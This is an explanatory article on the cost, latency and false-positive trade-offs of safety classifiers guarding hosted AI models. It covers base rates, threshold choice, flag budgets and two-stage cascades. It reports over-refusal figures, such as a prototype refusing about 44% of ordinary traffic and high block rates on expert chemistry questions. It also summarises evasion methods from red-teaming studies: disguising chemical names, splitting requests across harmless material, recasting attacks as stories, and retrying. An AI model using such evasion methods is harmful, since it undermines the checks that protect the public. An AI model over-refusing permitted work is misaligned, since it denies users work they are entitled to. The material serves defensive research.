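# Compute cost, latency and false positives of safeguards on hosted AI models

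## The checks around a hosted model and what each one costs

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers. People use it over the internet, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The provider can inspect every request because they all pass through its servers. Large providers also run safety classifiers, which are automated systems that score a request or an answer for a defined kind of harm, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Slower automated checks and human reviewers handle some of the requests and answers that the classifiers flag.

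All of these checks have drawbacks, which were considerable in early versions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 invited attackers failed to defeat in more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic acknowledged that it refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing power to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Engineers have since greatly reduced that overhead.

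### Tokens and the price of a second model

Language models process text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. To answer a request, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and each round can begin only after the previous one has finished. Models process existing text faster than they generate new text, because they can process all the existing tokens at once.

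Processing each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to estimate that a small model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. A classifier built from a language model has to process the same request and answer as the main model, so it adds computation roughly in proportion to its size. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the total cost can double if the checking model is about as capable as the model it checks.

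The time a check takes depends heavily on how much the checking model writes. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a checking model with 8 billion parameters, takes 29 milliseconds to give a verdict of about three tokens, while Roblox Guard takes 244 milliseconds to write about 54 tokens. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and its 8-billion-parameter version takes 792 milliseconds. GuardReasoner was also more accurate, scoring 81.0 on requests compared with 68.8 for Llama Guard 3, on a 100-point scale that combines missed harm and false alarms.

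### One request from arrival to answer

Suppose a virologist asks a hosted model why a cell culture infected with a respiratory virus keeps giving poor yields. The work is legitimate, but the request is dual-use because the same advice could help someone with harmful aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help that OpenAI restricts for users outside its vetted programmes.

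The first check can run before the model writes anything. On its Azure service, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classification models. A provider can stop a request that scores badly. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions a milder response, in which the company adds instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) to steer the answer away from harm.

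If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse it. Developers train models to decline some requests outright and to answer others only in part. In OpenAI's biology tests without the classifiers, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe requests and wrongly declined 2.2% of the benign ones. This layer doesn't need a second model at answer time. It is weaker against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the company's previous model. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

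Providers check the answer separately, often while the model is still writing it. They usually stream an answer, sending the text to the user as it is written. OpenAI scans the messages of all Astra conversations in two stages. A fast classifier decides only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The virologist's question does, so the conversation goes to a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules. That model matches the answer to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. When these classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream and runs a separate check. The virologist would see the text stop, then either continue or end there.

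Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, since a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. Providers therefore also analyse accounts afterwards. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then searches the summaries for patterns. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set risk level to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. The outcome can be closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, or a ban.

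### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A classifier produces a score, and a score above a chosen threshold is a flag. A flag may lead to a block, a second check or a review. Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample reply in which an answer scored 0.954 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.111 for harassment. The filter blocked the answer for dangerous content but not for harassment. Google lets its business customers choose among several thresholds for these categories, or switch the filter off.

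Wherever the threshold sits, the classifier can go wrong in two directions: it can miss harmful content, or it can flag harmless content, which is a false positive. A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives realistic proportions. SecureBio sent Astra, with safeguards on, a set of biology requests that the system ought to refuse and a set of benign ones. The system turned away 82.9% of the first set and allowed 95.3% of the second. With 1,000 requests of each kind, those rates would give these outcomes:

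| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 829 caught | 171 missed |
| 1,000 harmless requests | 47 false positives | 953 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the system flags, here 82.9%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 4.7%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 829 of 876, or about 95%. If the proportion of harmful requests changed, recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, but precision would change. It drops steeply when harmful requests are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the system flags, here 876 of 2,000. It is often the only one of these measures that a provider can calculate on live traffic, because nobody knows for certain which of those requests were harmful.

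OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned away 66.2% of the harmful requests in SecureBio's test and allowed 99% of the benign ones. For every thousand requests of each kind, Astra's safeguards turned away 167 more harmful requests and 37 more benign ones. SecureBio counted the model's evasive answers together with blocks, so the figures reflect the model's own behavior as well as the classifiers.

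### A block and a refusal

An unhelpful reply can be a refusal, where the model itself declines, or a block, where a classifier stops the request or the answer regardless of what the model would have done. The two look much the same to the virologist, but the difference matters for the cost of safeguards.

Software can usually distinguish a model's own refusal from a classifier's block. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, in the same form as any other answer. When a classifier steps in, the response has the "stop_reason" value "refusal", and another field gives a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The API still returns the block as a successful response, so a customer who monitors only error rates will miss it. Google's API gives a "blockReason" for a rejected prompt. When its configurable filters stop an answer, it gives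 the finish reason "SAFETY" and leaves the field for the text empty. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a block that returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", which can arrive in the middle of a stream.

"Refusal" can mean either a classifier's block or the model itself declining to answer. Anthropic's API labels a classifier's intervention a "refusal", while an Anthropic billing guide calls the same event a "classifier block". Cunningham and colleagues also include classifier blocks in their "refusal rates". The model's own refusals are harder to count because no field marks them, so a person or another program has to read the answers.

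### Who pays

The checks use computing power and take up the time of both users and human reviewers. Wrongly blocking people also disrupts their work and reduces their goodwill.

The provider pays for most of the computing power, though it can recover the money through its prices. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, so even a little extra computation per token adds up. OpenAI runs a monitor to detect when Astra acts outside its user's instructions, and says this comes "with significant compute cost". Customers pay directly for defences they add themselves. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports the largest overheads for Llama Guard and for SmoothLLM, a method that sends several altered copies of each prompt to the model. Running time and energy use rose in proportion to the number of tokens a defence generated.

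Delay affects both the user and the company whose product seems slow. Its length depends as much on the system's design as on the classifier. In *SentGuard* (2026), a single check at the end of an answer added 36 milliseconds, while pausing the model for 16 checks during the answer added 576. Both delays are short, but a flagged request can take longer. OpenAI advises developers to consider showing a loading spinner when it holds back a stream to run additional checks.

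A wrongly blocked user loses the answer and whatever time it takes to rephrase, retry on another model or complain. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If a customer company has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, suspicious cybersecurity traffic can cause the entire organisation to lose access for a time. Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers pay for requests blocked before any output in some categories of harm but not in others, and every blocked request counts against the customer's rate limit. The provider may also lose customers whose work keeps stopping.

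The provider pays for reviewers' time, which is the scarcest of the four because people can read only a small fraction of the traffic. Customers also do some of the work. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI asks customers who contest a mistaken block to provide the exact message, the time, the model and a redacted description of the task.

A provider can often reduce computing cost, latency or false positives only by increasing one of the others. Anthropic's older system used two classifiers, one for the request and a smaller one that checked only the answer. Attackers got past the second by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer looked harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single larger classifier that checks the answer together with the request. Attackers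 then found serious weaknesses about half as often, and the share of production traffic that the classifiers blocked fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, or about 350 fewer blocks per million requests. The computing cost of the safeguards rose by 50%. The direction of this trade-off is clear enough, though the comparison is imperfect because the two systems guarded different Claude models and some of the blocked requests deserved to be blocked.

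## Rare harm, false alarms and the choice of a threshold

The 95% precision for SecureBio's test of Astra was calculated assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. On a real service, the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful) is far lower, so most flagged requests are harmless even if the classifier rarely makes a mistake.

### Precision when harm is rare

Call the base rate b, recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N requests, b × N are harmful, and the classifier flags r × b × N of those. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

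precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, and one in a million is seriously harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The traffic and the base rate are round numbers for illustration. The 0.05% is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of that size over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A day's results would look like this:

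| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful exchanges | 950 | 50 |
| 999,999,000 harmless exchanges | about 500,000 | about 999.5 million |

Only 950 of the 500,950 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.2%. Checking every flag by hand would take thousands of full-time reviewers.

Better recall hardly improves precision, because a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of 0.2%. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten would raise precision to 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate.

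Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. Drawing on studies of power stations and paper mills, he also suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

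The same classifier can look excellent or hopeless depending on the base rate. With recall at 95% and the false positive rate at 0.05%, precision changes as follows:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 8 in 100 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 65.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% |

Published tests often use rates of harm near the top of this table. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy gains of up to 16.5 percentage points on a balanced test set for a classifier that monitors AI agents. Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate on the billion exchanges. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does better by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, though that is still 80,000 times one in a million. None of the models it tested kept both misses and false alarms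 low enough for reliable use.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which corresponds to the 1-in-10,000 row. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives in order to achieve useful recall.

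A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. In the billion-exchange example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by r / f, or 1,900. A second independent flag would multiply them by 1,900 again, raising the chance that the exchange was harmful from 0.2% to 78%. Real checks gain less than this because the same alarming words tend to trigger false alarms in both. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all.

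### What a miss costs

Half a million mistaken blocks a day might still be a fair price for 950 catches. That depends on the cost of a false alarm, C_fa, and the cost of a miss, C_miss. Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, given what the classifier can see. If the provider blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

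p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and points out that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. In its credit card example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because the customer is annoyed, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

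By the same logic, a provider that fears serious harm should block many requests that are probably harmless, which is the reasoning behind a safety margin. Making a mistaken block less harmful, for example by passing the request to a less capable model, lowers C_fa and justifies blocking at an even lower probability of harm.

The rule gives extreme results if C_miss is the full cost of a catastrophe. If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $10 billion, the threshold is a one-in-a-billion probability of harm. Suppose also that 1% of the billion daily exchanges concern biology, and that these include all the harmful requests and all the false alarms. The classifier would leave about 9.5 million biology exchanges unflagged each day, 50 of them harmful. That is one in 190,000, more than 5,000 times the threshold, so the provider would have to block every biology exchange, flagged or not.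 The provider could avoid this only if the classifier missed no more than about one harmful request every 100 days.

This calculation counts every miss as a catastrophe. C_miss should be the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the answer causes one that would not otherwise have happened. Many people who ask for harmful help will never act on it, and many of those who try will fail for other reasons. Some could have found the same help in a textbook or from another model. If the chance is one in 100,000, C_miss falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to about one in 10,000. Flagged biology requests have a one in 527 chance of being harmful, which is above that threshold, and unflagged ones are well below it, so the provider should block the flagged requests and answer the rest.

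If a rival model without safeguards already offers 99% of the same help, C_miss drops to $1,000 and the threshold rises to about 1%, so the provider should allow even the flagged requests. Elkan's full formula accounts for this because it uses the difference between the cost of allowing a harmful request and the cost of blocking it. Both costs must be measured from the same baseline.

The discount for other tools can be abused. If every provider points to the others' leniency, each can justify doing nothing, and the help stays available because none of them acts. The discount is smallest for the most capable new models, which may offer help that nothing else does. The dollar figures in this example are invented, and real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which was enough here to reverse the decision.

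### Prices hidden in the weights

A developer can put a price on misses without ever writing one down. The average cost of mistakes per request is

b × (1 − r) × C_miss + (1 − b) × f × C_fa

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate (b) and the severity of a miss (C_miss) and of a false alarm (C_fa) affect the best choice of classifier only through the ratio of b × C_miss to (1 − b) × C_fa. So if the base rate is known, any choice of weights for the two error rates implies how severe a miss is relative to a false alarm.

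To detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, for example, Kramár and colleagues at Google used a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations. They set its threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false positives for harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, they imply that a single miss is as bad as about 100,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic if one request in a million is an attack, even though ordinary false positives have ten times the weight of misses.

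The team had first given misses a weight of 1, and raised it because too many attacks were getting through. The weights determined both the threshold and which of 100 trained copies of the probe the team kept. For the design it used in most of its later experiments, the results were:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
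| Harmless short cybersecurity requests wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |

The heavier weight roughly halved the misses and tripled the false positives. Under either weighting, harmless cybersecurity requests were about ten times as likely as ordinary ones to be wrongly flagged.

Simpler ways of choosing a threshold also imply how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls a threshold "optimal" when it maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless content that passes, which gives the two error rates equal weight. If one in a million items is harmful, one miss then counts as much as a million false alarms.

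### Scores and probabilities

The cost rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A score is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten requests that score 0.9 are harmful. Training data usually contain a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic, so the scores need adjusting.

Elkan shows how to correct a classifier's score for a change in the base rate. The correction converts the score to odds, multiplies them by the odds of harm in live traffic, and divides by the odds of harm in the training data. For example, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If half the training examples were harmful but only one live request in a million is, the corrected probability of harm is about one in 10,000. The correction assumes that both harmful and harmless requests look the same on the live service as they did in training.

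A default threshold such as 0.5 gives different results depending on the classifier and how common harm is. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1. F1 combines precision and recall, so the best threshold depends on the share of test examples that are harmful. A service where harm is much rarer could need a far higher threshold.

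Accurate classifiers can still give unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between the probabilities that classifiers gave and how often they were right. LLaDA-Guard had the smallest gap, at 8.75 percentage points. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers tested, but their gaps were larger. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the range of outputs the protected model might produce, and reduced the gap to between 0.7 and 2.8 points on three models.

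Even an average error of 0.7 percentage points is 70 times the one in 10,000 threshold in the biology example. An average can overstate the error at the lowest probabilities, where nearly all traffic lies, but neither result shows that a provider can read such small probabilities directly from a score.

### Flag budgets

Providers can avoid estimating these costs and probabilities by setting a flag budget, the share of ordinary traffic they are willing to flag. They run the classifier on a sample of conversations and set the threshold so that it flags that share of them. They can then compare classifiers by how much harm each catches within the budget. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations.

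This method is practical, but it works only if the sample resembles live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their systems' thresholds with WildChat, and the systems blocked 0.036% to 0.073% of live traffic, somewhat less than planned. Other tests have missed their targets by more. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for AI agents that might obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20% on new cases. One monitor in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), also set for 10%, flagged only 1.3% of new harmless cases and caught just 54% of the harmful ones.

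A smaller false alarm budget also requires a larger sample. Gao uses a standard result for the minimum number of independent harmless examples needed to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is within budget. The minimum is 59 for a 5% budget, and the same formula gives about 3,000 for 0.1% and 6,000 for 0.05%. With the minimum number of examples, the provider could flag only content that scored above every example in the sample. Many messages from one person don't count as independent examples.

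Tight budgets also make some common measures of quality misleading. Researchers often report the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. This was 92% for one of Gao's monitors, yet at a 5% budget the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. A few harmless cases with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of most harmful ones. The test was small and used a 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

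A provider also cannot determine from the flag rate alone what share of its flags are correct. If a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges and one exchange in a million is harmful, nearly all of the flags are mistakes. If one in 2,500 were harmful and the classifier caught nearly all of the harmful ones, about 80% of the flags would be correct.

False positives can also be concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, which an average rate doesn't show. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) divided safe prompts into 98 groups and applied a single threshold that flagged 5% of the prompts overall. The threshold flagged no prompts in 71 of the groups and more than half of the prompts in another 7. To reduce this unevenness, the study rescales the scores within each group, using a small number of labelled examples. In Gao's data, one monitor flagged 2 of 75 harmless cases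 (2.67%), but both involved the workplace chat service Slack, so the false positive rate for Slack cases was 14.29%.

Two classifiers that flag the same share of traffic can therefore affect different people. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifier models to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other two. In the biology example, the false positive rate is 0.05% overall but 5% for biology questions.

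### From messages to users

A small rate per message can add up for someone who uses a model often. If each harmless message has an independent chance f of being flagged, the chance that n messages all get through is (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one flag is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, this gives:

| Harmless messages or calls | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
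| 20 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 9.5% |
| 600 | 25.9% |
| 2,000 | 63.2% |

At a false positive rate of 0.05% per call, someone who sends 20 messages a day, or 600 a month, would be wrongly flagged about once every three months. An AI agent might make 200 calls to a model during a single task, so about one task in ten would be interrupted. To keep that to one task in a hundred, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per call.

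Real errors are not independent, because people return to the same subjects and each new message in a conversation is usually checked along with the earlier ones. In an agent's task, a phrase that looks suspicious at call 40 may still be in the text at call 41. Gao shows that without the independence assumption, the chance of at least one flag can lie anywhere between f and n × f. For 600 messages at 0.05% each, the range is 0.05% to 30%.

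When false alarms cluster, most users get none and a few get them repeatedly. Suppose that 1% of users ask only about biology and have a 5% chance of a flag on each message, while nobody else is ever flagged. The average is still 0.05% per message. After 20 messages, 64% of the biology users would have been flagged at least once, and after 600, virtually all of them. Across all users, only about 1% would be affected in a month, compared with the 26% predicted by the independence formula.

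OpenAI's figures suggest a similar pattern in real conversations. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users. If such messages were spread at random, the two rates would imply that the average user sends about seven messages a week. If users send more than that on average, the messages must be concentrated among fewer people. For signs of emotional reliance, the rates are 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users, which would imply five messages a week. These figures are estimates of signs of distress, not of false positives, but a classifier that reacts to such topics would probably make its mistakes in clusters too.

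### Attackers who adapt

The 95% recall in the billion-exchange example assumes that harmful requests stay the same. Real attackers change their wording when a request fails, so recall measured on known attacks is probably too high. Kramár and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story. They counted a rewrite as a success only if it got past the probe and the answer was still harmful. Their probe missed 8.6% of the plain attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones.

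Attackers can also try again. In the same study, repeating the first kind of rewrite worked better than using feedback from failed attempts to improve it. An attack with a 20% chance of success each time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The true figure would be lower for requests that are unusually hard to disguise, and repeated failures may draw attention to the account.

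A strict threshold can still miss harmful inputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example so that the classifier catches them all, and tests it with 100 harmful examples. Even if future attacks come from the same source, 100 examples can only rule out a miss rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to new styles of attack.

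How much effort testers put in also matters. In Anthropic's paid testing programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the target questions from its two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A fall in recall can be hard to see on a live service. If recall in the billion-exchange example dropped from 95% to 58%, the classifier would miss 420 harmful exchanges a day instead of 50. The number of flags would fall by less than 0.1%, from 500,950 to 500,580.

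## Separate classifier models and two-stage screening

A common way to build a safety classifier is to train a small language model to judge the conversations of a larger one. The small model can already process ordinary text in many languages, so its developers only need to teach it what to flag. It runs separately from the model it guards, and a provider can retrain it without changing that model. The main drawback is the extra compute needed to process every conversation a second time.

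### From written rules to a trained classifier

To train Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden part includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed part is much longer and covers harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and everyday requests, such as gardening advice. It also covers harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier looks only for chemical weapons.

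A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team removes examples in which the model refused, then varies the rest by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless requests from contractors. With this method, the team doesn't need to find thousands of real dangerous conversations, which would be difficult when harm is rare. To cover a new threat, the team can add a category to the list and generate more examples.

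Including the harmless examples generated from the allowed list made the classifiers more than 40% more robust to attack. A classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives high scores to both. Its developers then have to raise the threshold to keep false positives within a fixed limit, which lets more attacks through.

The first system used an input classifier for the request and an output classifier for the answer. The input classifier read the whole request inside a fixed template with a question about whether the conversation was harmful, followed by the start of a reply. Its score was the probability that the reply would continue with "harmful".

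After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the estimate crosses the threshold. The classifier generates no text, and each estimate reuses the computations for earlier tokens. In tests, the input classifier's method was more accurate for answers too, but Sharma and colleagues chose token-by-token scoring because it made streaming simpler.

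A single high score is enough to stop a stream, and the system can't take the decision back. The training reflects this. If p_t is the classifier's estimate after token t, the training compares the true label with

(1 − ω) × p_t + ω × (the highest estimate so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 so that every token contributes to learning at first. It rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training, and from then on the classifier learns from the same quantity that will trigger a block.

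Sharma and colleagues tested whether the classifier stops harmful answers soon enough. They took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each blocked answer at the token where the classifier would have stopped the stream. In 117 cases, or about 1.2% of attempts, the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

### The cost of the first usable version

The prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks used classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could earn up to $15,000, but none got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten target questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for real use. A system that refuses so much ordinary traffic should be hard to break, so the attack results alone couldn't show that a practical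 version would be secure.

For the next version, the team built both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the allowed list, generated more varied training data and reset the thresholds. This version stopped all but 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks and added an estimated 23.7% to the computing cost. It raised the refusal rate, which here includes classifier blocks, by 0.38 percentage points. The team also tried instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to spot dangerous content, without training it for the task. All three variants of this approach were less secure, refused more traffic and cost more than the trained Haiku classifiers.

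The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. According to Anthropic, it was not statistically significant. It also applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader list, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

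Average figures also conceal much higher rates for chemists:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the chemical weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
| Users' chemistry questions from WildChat | 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that the model refused |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of security. Using a small model to guard a more capable one therefore saves computing power but tends to block more harmless questions from experts, which are the hardest for it to judge.

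The 23.7% is an estimate based on token counts and API prices. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens, including any earlier conversation and documents, and the average answer was 607 tokens. The input classifier reads the input and the output classifier reads the answer, so about 97% of the text they process is input. The overhead therefore depends mostly on the cost of running the small model on long prompts. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each answer only once, when it is complete, and that the system stores the fixed template instead of processing it every time. API prices also include the provider's profit, so they are only a rough guide to the computing power used.

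Anthropic then tested a chemical weapons version in a week-long public demo in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four people passed all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Still, the system had stopped more than 95% of synthetic attacks, and it failed within a week against people who could keep adjusting their approach.

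### Reading the answer together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues found that, besides having the model disguise its answers, attackers exploited the gap between the two classifiers by spreading requests across harmless-looking material that the input classifier did not flag. These methods often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions dropped from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The drops varied enough to suggest that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

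A single classifier, called an exchange classifier, replaced the pair. It reads the request, then reads the answer in small batches as the main model writes it, with the request still in its context. A hidden request often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting the pieces together, and a disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the instructions that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing type of input classifier, without special training, and let it continue reading into the answer.

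The 50% increase in compute came from using a larger model to read the answers. In the older pair, a model smaller than Haiku read them. The increase is surprisingly large, since answers made up only 3% of the text in Sharma and colleagues' sample. This is probably because reading an answer as it appears takes much more compute per token than reading a prompt. A classifier can process a long prompt in one pass and reuse stored results from earlier turns, but it has to process a streamed answer in many small steps.

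The security gain is less certain than the compute cost. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older pair in 695,000 attempts, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000. That is about half as many per attempt, but if the two systems had been equally secure, there would still have been about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 in the exchange classifier.

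Four of the attacks on the older pair also worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### Screening in two stages

A provider can reduce the cost of a good classifier by using it less often. In a cascade, a cheap first classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive second classifier. If the first costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

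c1 + e × c2

Cunningham and colleagues used a first classifier about a third the size and cost of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the second classifier on everything (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43). The first classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost (0.33 / 0.43), which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The formula also shows where further savings could come from. These are the costs of a cascade as a percentage of the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic:

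| Cost of first classifier relative to second | 2% escalated | 10% escalated | 30% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 35% | 43% | 63% |
| One tenth | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| One hundredth | 3% | 11% | 31% |

If the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second, escalating less traffic hardly helps. Even if it escalated nothing, total compute would fall only by a factor of three. A first classifier that uses much less compute saves far more, which is why Anthropic's later production system uses a probe for this stage. When the first classifier uses almost no compute, the total depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. If they tend to be longer, e should be their share of the text.

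The first classifier can wrongly flag many exchanges because a flag only triggers a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a request to a manager instead of turning it down. In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier escalated about one exchange in ten, and the whole system blocked 0.036% of traffic. The second classifier therefore blocked about one in 280 of the exchanges that reached it.

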